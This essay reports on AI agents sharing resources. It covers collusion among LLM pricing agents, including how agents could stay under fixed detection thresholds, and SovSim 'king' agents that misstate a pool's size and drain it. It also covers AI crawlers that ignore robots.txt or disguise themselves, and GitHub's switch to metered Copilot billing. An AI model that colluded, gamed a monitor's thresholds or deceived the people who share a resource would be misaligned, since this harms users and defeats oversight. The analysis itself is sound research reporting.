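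The program penalised much the same things that the tiers measure, so firms might be able to raise prices without being fined or counted above tier 0. If both firms cut their competitive output of each product by 23 per cent, market shares and specialisation would stay the same, and the run would count as tier 0. But the price would rise to 71.8, higher than under full division, and each firm would earn 1,588 instead of 1,444. The lower profits in the table don't rule this out, because fines reduce profits too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

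Collusion would be harder to detect in SCARCE because two agents that take turns in first place leave much the same record as two agents whose needs happen to alternate. The operator might have to read their messages to tell the difference. Messaging also makes collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could communicate, and less under regulatory oversight. Sellers under pressure to make more profit colluded sooner and more strongly.

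The operator of a machine like the one in SCARCE could also use software to sort the bids and break ties at random. This would stop agents from using their ballots to carry out a deal, but they could still agree on what to bid.

Clearing the agents' memories would be more drastic. In pilot runs for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents set prices as rival firms, and three of five pairs colluded. When both agents in these three pairs stayed, prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 later periods. Prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods when a fresh agent replaced one of them, and in 1 of 30 when both were replaced. But the new agents first set prices above even the monopoly level, so replacement ended the collusion without restoring competition. A coding agent that lost its memory would also forget what it had learned about its task.

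## Allocators that serve themselves and allocators that serve users

The program that fined firms for dividing the market gained nothing from the fines, but operators usually gain from the resource they control, by charging for it or using it themselves. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026) uses a simulation called SovSim to give one AI agent more power over a shared pool than the other agents have. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained an allocator that keeps nothing for itself and is scored on what the users keep.

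### Four games with one pool

In SovSim, four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. An ordinary agent may take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent's payoff in a round is

payoff = own take ÷ 3 + amount left in the pool ÷ 4

Taking another $3 from the pool earns an agent $1 but lowers everyone's share of the remainder by 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents and the other three lose 75 cents each. In a single round, selfish agents would each take $30 and earn $10, although they would each earn $30 if nobody took anything. Over several rounds, they have a further reason to hold back, because if each takes $15, the pool refills completely and everyone earns $20 a round.

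The four games differ only in the powers of one agent:

- Equals: all four choose at the same time.
- Boss: three workers choose first. The boss sees what each took and then takes up to $30.
- King: three peasants choose first, and the king may then take everything that is left.
- King with announcement: as before, but only the king sees the size of the pool at the start of the round. It tells the peasants a number, which may be false.

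The agents can't talk to one another, and the prompts don't recommend greed or restraint. The table gives the survival rate over five runs of each game.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
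| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

For the first six models, which make up the main study, the survival rate fell by an average of 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who made announcements. For the other five, it fell by 12, 68 and 88 per cent. How much a boss lowers survival therefore depends a lot on the model, while most models failed with a king. The titles had little effect on survival. When the prompts called the king "Agent D", GPT-4o still survived every run and GPT-4o-mini still survived none.

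Equals did much better here than in GovSim, where GPT-4o's fishery lasted in only about half the runs. SovSim is easier, because agents earn something from what they leave behind and no agent can take more than a quarter of a full pool. The survival rate is also generous, because it counts runs in which the agents empty the pool in the last round. Groups of Llama, Grok and Gemini agents earned exactly $920 in every run among equals, which is what four agents get if they take $15 each for eleven rounds and then empty the pool in the twelfth and last.

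### Why the kings emptied the pool

A selfish king that looked ahead would have kept the pool going until the last round, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapses. In one GPT-4o-mini run, the peasants left $78 in the pool. The king worked out its payoff for that round only, took $72 and earned $25.50. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and let the pool refill completely. By taking more, it gained $4.50 but, assuming the peasants carried on as before, gave up $21 in each of the eleven remaining rounds. All five of the model's runs with a king ended this way.

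GPT-4o's kings did roughly that, taking around $15 a round for most of the game and about $75 in the twelfth round, when one of them wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration".

Some collapses began with the peasants. Those played by o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5 expected the king to take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could first. That reasoning is correct in a single round, but over twelve rounds it can cause the collapse they expected. In Gemini's game, the peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but the king took less than its own share in all but one round, and the pool lasted.

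The $30 cap on the boss made the biggest difference with GPT-5. Without the cap, GPT-5's kings ruined the pool within four rounds on average, but the pool survived every run with it. The capped boss took about $30 in every round, and the workers made room by taking about $9 each. The total was about $57, just under the $60 that a full pool can replace. By the payoff formula, the boss earned $25.75 a round, over a third more than each worker's $18.75. Equal shares of $15 would have given everyone $20.

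In the fourth game, the kings of the first six models misstated the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The instructions told the king that its number need not be true and warned the peasants of this. Most kings understated the pool, which can persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. The announcements didn't shorten the pool's life by a statistically detectable amount, but the kings' share of what the peasants left rose from 56 to 65 per cent. But one o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing and explained that it wanted to preserve the resource. The peasants could not have known from the announcement alone whether this king meant to take the hidden $40 or leave it in the pool.

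### Human bosses and kings

SovSim borrows its roles and payoff formula from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) had 280 students play once, for money, in groups of four. In the groups that shared a pool, a boss made no significant difference to the total taken (p = 0.71), but a king raised it significantly. Peasants took an average of $16.59 each, leaving about $70, of which the king took about $48. By these averages, a group with a king earned about $55. It could have earned $120 by taking nothing, and the least it could have earned was $40.

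Human kings took an average of $48.16, which is $18.16 more than the $30 limit for everybody else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares its AI kings with only the $18.16, and concludes that GPT-4o's kings were closest to people and that Llama's and GPT-4o-mini's took three to four times as much as people did. The next table instead compares the full amounts taken, using the first round of each SovSim run.

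| Player | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $16.59 | $70.23 | $48.16 |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84.00 | $17.40 |
| o3 | $19.80 | $60.60 | $12.60 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73.20 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39.00 | $28.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $75.60 | $72.60 |

The kings played by four of the six models took less than the human kings, and Llama's came closest to the human share. This is weak evidence about who is greedier. The human kings were students playing a single round, in which a purely selfish king takes everything, while the models' kings had eleven more rounds at stake.

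Cox and colleagues also ran a version of the pool game in which each player owned $10 and could put some of it into a group fund, where it tripled. The king could take from what the peasants had put in. The king's power and the possible payoffs were the same as in the pool game, and peasants left nearly as much for the group, $15.84 each compared with $13.41. Yet kings took an average of only 63 cents from the fund, compared with $18.16 beyond their limit in the pool game. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who pays into a fund has given the king something, whereas one who takes only a little from a common pool has still left the king with less than there was at the start.

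### A king is not yet an operator

Like many operators, the king moves last, sees what each user has taken and, in the fourth game, controls what users know about the resource. But unlike an operator who sets quotas, it can't refuse a request, limit anyone's use or charge a price. It harvests after the peasants and decides only about what they leave.

So the king can destroy the pool but can't protect it. Suppose three peasants each take $30. If the king takes nothing, $30 is left, which doubles to $60, and the peasants can take all of it in the next round. An operator that took nothing for itself could save the pool by capping each peasant at $20.

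A king also gains by using up the pool, while an operator that charges a toll earns only as long as users come. In the server example, even the toll that maximised revenue left a total gain of 90 out of a possible 96. The server is a flow resource, so a king could take an hour of it but not deplete it. SovSim's survival rates are therefore better evidence about a powerful user of a stock resource than about a company that runs a server.

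### A planner scored on what users keep

Koster and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call their allocator a social planner. It controls a pool of up to 200 units, and in each round it offers each of four human players part of the pool or nothing. Players keep some of their offer and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent as it enters the pool. A game lasts 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this. Nobody can talk or punish.

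Players have to return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71 per cent, to keep the pool full. Together they then keep 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game ends.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three simple rules. The equal rule splits the pool equally among the four players. The proportional rule divides it according to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averages the two. Suppose four players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, and the equal rule gives everyone 14.7, including the two who returned nothing. Returning a unit adds 1.4 to the pool, but only 0.35 of that comes back to the person who returned it, so a player gains more in the short run by keeping everything.

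The proportional rule gives 19.6 to the first player and 39.2 to the last. As long as the pool is below its maximum, each player gets back 1.4 times what they returned, as if from a private account. This rewards returning, but the two players who returned nothing now receive nothing. They then have nothing to return in the next round, so a single lapse excludes them permanently.

Koster and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and shifts towards those that score better. The planner's score was the total that all players kept over the game. This training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers recorded 537 games with people under various rules and trained neural networks to predict how much a player would return, given the offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. Four of these simulated players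 stood in for people while the planner practised. Then 160 new groups of people played, 40 under each of four rules.

| Rule | Games in which someone was still active in round 40 | Games in which all four were |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% |

The planner's main advantage was that players kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Their totals were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It was lower still under the equal and mixed rules, but mostly because nobody had much. The planner kept all four players active in only slightly more games than the mixed rule did.

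### What the planner did, and a rule that people preferred

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the policy in more detail. When the pool was low, the planner gave more to players who returned a lot. When the pool was nearly full, it shared more equally. It often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. Excluded players can't add anything to the pool, so letting them back in can improve the planner's score even if it is scored only on the total.

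From this behaviour they built a rule that fits in one line. It is a mixture of the equal and proportional rules, in which the equal part has the weight

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone receives the same amount. The weight on equal division falls to about a third at 190 units, a tenth at 180, and almost zero at 100. The exponent has to be high because players who rejoin when the pool is low receive too little to participate properly again.

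In a second experiment, players kept about as much under this simple rule as under the planner, and their totals were more equal. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on all the games so far. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each, players kept more in total under the new planner, but their totals were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but, for the planner, described only its goal.

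Experience with the planner helped groups. Those that played three games in a row under the retrained planner kept more in the third game than in the first. Groups under the proportional rule kept less, even though their instructions explained that the pool would last if everyone kept no more than 29 per cent.

### Many small pools

A planner that works for four people and one pool may fail when users share many overlapping pools. Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network of 50 individuals, each at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute resources to the pools they belong to, the contributions grow by up to 50 per cent, and a planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who did better, and those with too few resources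 can't cooperate. The planner's reward is the average amount individuals own.

The simple rules failed much as they had with people. Cooperation fell to nearly zero under equal division and stayed at about half under proportional division, which had a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks with a few very well-connected members, the learned planner got nearly everyone to cooperate within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

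Without guidance, the planner never raised cooperation above 90 per cent in eight training runs. When it first imitated a set of hand-written rules, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in seven of eight runs. That set included a version of the pool-dependent rule from Koster and colleagues. When the rule was left out, cooperation again never exceeded 90 per cent in eight runs.

Qin and colleagues then tested the planner on new networks for 20,000 steps, a hundred times longer than in training. On two of the four types of network, cooperation and resources rose at first and later declined, while inequality grew. A simpler rule derived from the planner kept working on all four. It depends on how rich a pool's members are and how many neighbours its centre has. If the centre has few neighbours, the rule sometimes lets it keep more of its own pool. At moderately connected centres, the rule mostly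 rewards contributions, and at the best-connected ones it shares more equally when the members are rich.

All the participants were simulated, and they only copy success. They can't resent or misunderstand a rule, which mattered to the players in the earlier study. The failure on new networks is still relevant to an operator, because an allocator that did well in a short test may do worse when its users are connected differently or the test runs longer.

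### The allocator's aims and its power

The learned planner has more power over its users than any king in SovSim, because it decides what everyone gets and can give someone nothing. Yet its users did better than under rules that left it no discretion, so concentrated power does not by itself ruin a shared pool.

But the two studies don't isolate the effect of the allocator's aim. One has AI users and the other has human users, and their games have different rules. The planner was also trained on many simulated games beforehand, while the kings were general-purpose models following a prompt. A clean test would give the same allocator different aims in the same game. The permanent leaders in the GovSim fishery come closer to that, but they could only try to persuade the other users.

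A capable allocator that served itself would also be harder to recognise than GPT-4o-mini's kings. Suppose the planner could keep part of the pool. When the pool is full, the players must return 143 of the 200 units each round, which leaves 57 to consume. A selfish planner would need the pool to last as much as a benevolent one, so it would take as many of the 57 units as it could without discouraging the players from returning the 143. Both planners could have a survival rate of 100 per cent, as GPT-5's boss did while it earned more than its workers, so only the division of the 57 units would distinguish them.

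Even when an allocator takes nothing for itself, its designers have to define what serving users means. Koster and colleagues used the total that players kept, and the retrained planner beat the simple rule on that measure. But the players preferred the simple rule, which gave them slightly less in total and divided it more evenly.

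## AI crawlers on the open web

The learned planner could cut off a player who returned too little, and the player could not get around the decision. The owner of a public website also has the right to turn visitors away, but often has no dependable way to do so, which makes the web an awkward case for the idea that an operator controls access to real resources. Many of a site's visitors are now crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically by following links. AI companies use them to gather training data, supply search tools and look things up while a user or an agent waits.

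### A request in a text file

Most sites still rely on robots.txt, a convention from 1994. A site's owner puts a file of that name at a fixed address, where a crawler can read it before fetching anything else. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may visit. An owner might let Google's crawler go everywhere, confine all others to one folder, and ask them to wait 30 seconds between pages.

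A crawler that ignores robots.txt gets the same pages as one that obeys it. Crawlers also identify themselves in the user agent, a short text they send with each request, and they can write anything there. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a preference signal "being asked to do the work of a licensing system". By Schlager and Ostrom's standard, robots.txt is not a rule, because nobody enforces it.

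Many website owners have begun restricting AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, these restrictions covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5 per cent of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers comply with robots.txt files. They replaced a permissive file on one busy site at their university with three stricter versions, each for two weeks. The first version's rule was to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second's was to visit only one folder, and the third's was to stay out altogether. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

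| Crawler | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the folder | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
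| Headless Chrome (a browser without a screen) | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all bots | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

The first column shows the share of pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds, and the other two show the share of requests that robots.txt allowed. The strictest version allowed crawlers to fetch only robots.txt itself, so Applebot's 4.3 per cent means that about 96 per cent of its requests broke the rule.

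Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages support this, but the crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic all obeyed the strictest rule completely. The high average for waiting overstates the rule's effect, because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced, and a single visit counted as full compliance. The average for search engines may understate their compliance. As a group they scored 18.6 per cent on staying out, but the five that Kim and colleagues list separately scored between 36 and 100 per cent. Other crawlers must have lowered the group's average, possibly including those the file had exempted.

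The experiment could only score crawlers under the names they gave. Some violations probably came from bots using a reputable crawler's name, and bots that pass for ordinary browsers don't appear in the table as crawlers. Even a correctly identified crawler may have an outdated copy of the rules. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file containing the rules at least once a week.

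The 30-second request resembles the safe catch figure that helped GovSim's agents, but those agents had mostly miscalculated, whereas a crawler that ignores the file may have interpreted it correctly.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has published some of the most detailed figures on the load that crawling creates. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs that copy pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media collection. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) repeats the 50 per cent figure but describes it as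 growth in overall bandwidth, which is a broader claim.

Because of caching, some requests use far more computing resources than others. The data centre nearest a reader keeps a copy of each article opened and serves it to later readers. Requests for articles it has not stored go to a core data centre, which has to look the page up. A thousand people in one region who read the same article may need only one such lookup, as long as nobody edits the article in between, while a crawler that reads a thousand rarely read articles may need one for each.

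Mueller and colleagues noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core data centres behaved as a web browser would, by running the JavaScript code in the page. On closer inspection, at least 65 per cent of this expensive traffic came from bots, although bots accounted for only about 35 per cent of page views. If both shares describe the same traffic, one page view by a bot causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person:

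(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.45

The true ratio could be lower, because some traffic counted as human came from bots. In 2025 the Foundation reclassified several months of traffic after an unusual rise in May and June. Heise's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that much of that rise came from bots built to escape detection. If bots had made 45 per cent of the page views and their share of the expensive traffic were unchanged, the ratio would be about 2.3.

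Mueller and colleagues point out that growing everyday use by bots also leaves less spare capacity for surges in demand from people. One such surge followed Jimmy Carter's death in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage, but many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the Foundation's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Engineers relieved the congestion by rerouting traffic.

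### From requests to refusals

Site owners can make the request binding by routing visitors through a machine that can reject them. Cloudflare sells this service. Its network receives traffic before the site's own server does, and according to Signal Census' *Cloudflare Just Made Scraping a Pricing Problem*, it stands in front of roughly a fifth of the public web. Since 1 July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers on every newly added site unless the owner lets them in. With this default, owners don't have to keep track of new crawlers and their names, as they do with robots.txt.

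Wikimedia wanted to stay open but limited automated access. *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its policies. It then turned to its APIs, which let programs request data without loading ordinary web pages. About 33 per cent of API requests came from users it couldn't identify. The plan in *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) set low limits for anonymous requests from March and higher ones for identified users from April. It exempted bots that a wiki community had approved and tools running on Wikimedia's own servers.

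By mid-June the limits applied to all of the Wikimedia Foundation's APIs, according to its *Tech News 2026* (2026). The same notice extended the identification requirement to dumps, the bulk copies of Wikimedia's content that anyone can download. From the end of June, the Foundation would block automated downloads with an empty or generic user agent.

In general, crawlers with stronger identification get a higher limit. This rewards truthful naming, whereas under robots.txt a truthful name only made a crawler easier to exclude.

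Companies that need more can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021. IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* describes it as a commercial service that offers data in a form machines can read easily, guaranteed uptime and a support team. In June 2026 the Foundation raised the number of free monthly requests to one Enterprise interface from 5,000 to 50,000.

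*Mining the commons* treats paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the enclosure of a commons, though it also says scraping makes Wikipedia's donors subsidise AI companies. "Enclosure" fits only loosely, because anyone may still read and reuse the articles for free, and the companies are paying for fast and reliable delivery. The criticism would be much stronger if the free routes became too slow to be useful.

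In the discussion of the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB objected that the Wikimedia Foundation had told crawlers to use dumps but had published none of Wikimedia Commons for over a decade. Companies that wanted all of its media files had no approved way to get them. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape content that is available in dumps or through Enterprise, because they prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points can be true, and a dump would help researchers and archives even if the companies ignored it.

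HaeB also wondered how the Foundation's media speed limit of 25 megabits per second would affect someone copying all of Commons, which held 144 million files at the time. Even at an average of only one megabyte per file, the download would take about a year and a half. The limit matters because Wikimedia's principles promise a right to fork, which lets anyone who distrusts a project's operator copy the project and continue it elsewhere.

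### A server that answers with a price

Cloudflare's pay per crawl lets an owner charge crawlers as well as admit or block them. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* relies on status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been part of the web's standards for decades with almost no use. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The crawler requests a page, and Cloudflare replies with code 402 and a price.
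2. The crawler either gives up or repeats the request with a note that it accepts exactly that price. It can also skip the first step by stating the most it would pay.
3. If the crawler's identity and offer pass the checks, it receives the page and a record of the charge.
4. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings on to the site owner.

The lowest price is one US cent per request, according to the scraper developer Godberry Studios. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) is a first-hand account by the owner of a donor database with 1.5 million pages. At one cent a page, crawling the whole database would cost $15,000. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 of its pages a day, which would cost $1,170. Amazon paid nothing and the crawler never sent the site a visitor, so the owner blocked it.

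Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* explains that an owner sets one price for a whole site. In the server example, the efficient toll of 8 equalled the harm that one more user did to the rest. A flat price per page can't match the harm from each request on a site like Wikipedia, where a cached page costs far less to deliver than an uncached one. But many owners probably want payment for their content more than for the load on their servers, and a flat price is good enough for that.

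There is more evidence that sites refuse crawlers than that crawlers pay. Pay per crawl began in July 2025 as a private test. PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication* reports that in August Cloudflare made customised 402 replies generally available, so that site owners could send licensing terms to crawlers they turned away. That shows interest among sellers. A crawler's operator has little reason to pay if disguising the crawler costs less, so the cost of evasion limits what any site can charge.

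### Who gets round the limits, and who doesn't

After sites began to limit requests from data centres and from single internet addresses, crawler operators turned to residential proxy services, which sell access to home internet connections and mobile phones. Each request then appears to come from a different household. *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* reports that such networks have up to hundreds of millions of addresses and that a site can do little against them.

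Suppose ten crawlers each take 1,000 pages a day from a site, and six of them obey robots.txt. If the owner uses that file to ask all ten to leave, traffic falls from 10,000 pages a day to 4,000, and only those six lose access. If the owner instead enforces a daily limit of 100 pages per address, the six get 600 pages in total, while the other four still take 4,000 by spreading their requests over ten addresses each. The limit doesn't hold against crawlers that use several addresses, and the cap on the energy reserve had the same weakness.

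After a year of fighting bots, PatronView's owner still counted 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person. On one day, 3.6 million requests came from Chinese bots. Visitors solved only 0.24 per cent of the site's CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines, and the owner believes the bots don't try to solve them. PatronView is one site with an unusually large number of pages, so its ratio is a poor guide to the average.

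Archives are among the users that lose access. Techdirt, citing a Nieman Lab analysis, reports that by May 2026 more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves copies of web pages. Several large publishers had begun to block the Archive because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from its collection. They did not object to the Archive's own use of the pages. The public loses a record of local news, while AI companies can still try to scrape the newspapers directly.

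Measures against AI crawlers can also affect researchers and small projects. The digital-rights group EFF calls automated access a fundamental technique of archivists and computer scientists. It recommends rate limits aimed at the bots that cause the load, and warns that CAPTCHAs and similar checks reduce privacy and make sites harder to use. Petrillo and Müller, who work at Wikimedia, acknowledge in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that measures against harmful crawlers can affect everyone who reuses the content, because any bot can pretend to be another.

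A 2026 case involved AI agents rather than conventional crawlers. After other organisations reported break-ins by AI agents, the Foundation investigated its own traffic and found millions of API requests that it attributes to agents operated by OpenAI. The agents also crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May, while it was still introducing its API limits. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), half the queries from outside timed out, and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

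The Wikimedia Foundation says the agents may have caused the outage but has not established that they did. It stresses how hard it was to find out whose agents they were. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) also reports that OpenAI is not one of Wikimedia's paying partners.

### A lake that closes

In GovSim, agents that overfish empty the lake and then have nothing to catch. Crawling doesn't deplete a site in this way. Wikipedia has as many articles after a crawl as before it, and a server regains its capacity once the load falls. A selfish crawler has less reason to hold back than a selfish fisher because it keeps its copy whatever happens to the site, while the host pays for the extra servers and staff time and readers put up with slow pages.

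Heavy crawling of an open website this year leaves crawlers with less access next year, so the site behaves a little like a resource stock. But the loss depends on the host's decision rather than a growth rate, so the host can reverse it, as Wikimedia partly did when it raised the free allowance. The host can also keep access open for users it approves of, whereas an overfished lake is empty for careful fishers too.

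The people who write Wikipedia may be the closest equivalent to a fish stock. After the reclassification, human page views were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the Foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer contributors. It blames the decline partly on search engines that use AI to answer questions directly. In a Pew Research Center study of Google searches that *terms.txt* cites, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did, though Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Limiting the rate at which crawlers fetch articles would not bring back readers who stay away because an AI product has already answered their questions.

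If an experimenter replaced GovSim's lake with a web server and changed nothing else, the survival rate would be 100 per cent however much the agents took. The result would not reflect the host's bill or any closing of access. A realistic version would need a host that pays the bill and can change the terms of access between rounds, and agents that can hide their identity. The experimenter could then measure how much the host spends and how much access remains for agents that obeyed the host's terms.

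In such a game, some agents might hold back to keep the site open. Others might hurry to copy everything before the limits arrive, much as SovSim's peasants emptied the pool because they expected the king to empty it. An experiment with a passive lake can't show which they would do, because the lake responds to them only by shrinking.

Open-access runs are still informative about the period before the host reacts, which can be long. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of museums, libraries and archives, found that 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise recently, and 27 of them blamed bots collecting AI training data. Few had been tracking bots beforehand, and many discovered the growth only when it overwhelmed their service.

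## GitHub's move from flat fees to metered use

A public website often can't tell who is behind a request. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, can tell more easily because people need an account to store code there or to use Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Even so, coding agents strained the service badly in 2026, and GitHub replaced Copilot's flat fee with charges based on use.

### From ten times the capacity to thirty

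In October 2025 GitHub began work on a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale (GitHub, 2026, *An update on GitHub availability*). The main reason it gave was coding agents, whose use had accelerated sharply from the second half of December. Agents save changes to code (commits) and propose that a project adopt them (pull requests). One pull request can involve a dozen systems, including storage, search, permissions and notifications, and a delay in any of them can slow the others.

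The post appeared in late April, when the monthly records were 1.4 billion commits and 90 million merged pull requests. By August they had reached 2.9 billion commits and about 130 million merged pull requests, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

These totals include people's work as well as agents'. But The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* reports that over 40 per cent of pull requests in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. If the same shares hold for merged pull requests, agents' drafts grew from about 15 million a month to 52 million, while the rest grew only from 75 million to 78 million. The months don't match exactly, but the figures support GitHub's explanation.

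### What a flat fee leaves free

Until June 2026, Copilot Pro cost $10 a month and Pro+ cost $39, and both included an allowance of "premium requests". A quick question could use as much of this allowance as an agent session lasting several hours. The plans therefore limited how many requests subscribers made but hardly limited how much computing each request used.

The flat fee influenced who subscribed, but once someone had paid, a longer session cost them nothing more, so among subscribers the arrangement was close to open access. If a session uses $6 of computing and its result is worth $2 to the subscriber, the subscriber runs it anyway, and $4 of value is lost.

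GitHub pays for that computing. When capacity is short, other subscribers' requests also slow down or fail. Hardin's herders bore the whole loss among themselves and had no one to set limits, whereas much of the loss at GitHub fell on the company itself, which set the terms and so had a strong reason to change them.

A higher flat fee would not have solved the problem. Suppose nine light subscribers cost $5 a month each to serve and one heavy subscriber costs $355. A monthly fee of $40 per subscriber covers the $400 total. But if the light subscribers value the service at only $20 a month, they leave, and GitHub then has to charge the remaining subscriber $355 to cover its costs.

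On 20 April 2026, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though existing customers could still upgrade. It also tightened its session and weekly limits, which counted tokens and gave some models a higher weight. GitHub said the session limit protected the service from overload at peak times, while the weekly limit contained the cost of long tasks that ran in parallel. Subscribers who reached the session limit had to wait for it to reset. Those who reached the weekly limit could continue if they had premium requests left, but Copilot then chose the model.

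By then, a few requests often cost GitHub more than the subscriber paid for the month. GitHub said this was its problem to solve and offered refunds. It also began warning subscribers in their coding tools when they approached a limit.

### Paying by the token

A week later, in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with credits on 1 June. How many credits a task uses depends on the model and the number of tokens read and written. GitHub said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of agents and could no longer do so. It also expected metering to keep the service reliable and reduce the need to restrict heavy users.

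One credit is worth one cent. GitHub first planned to include credits worth each plan's price, but the final allowances for individuals were larger, as Jacobs reports in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits | Value at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,500 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | 20,000 | $200 |

Subscribers who never use up their monthly allowance still pay nothing extra for one more task, so for them the plan still works like a flat fee. Metering affects those who would run out, because each credit they use leaves less for the rest of the month. They can buy more, although GitHub reserves the right in its June 2026 billing update to cap an individual's extra credits.

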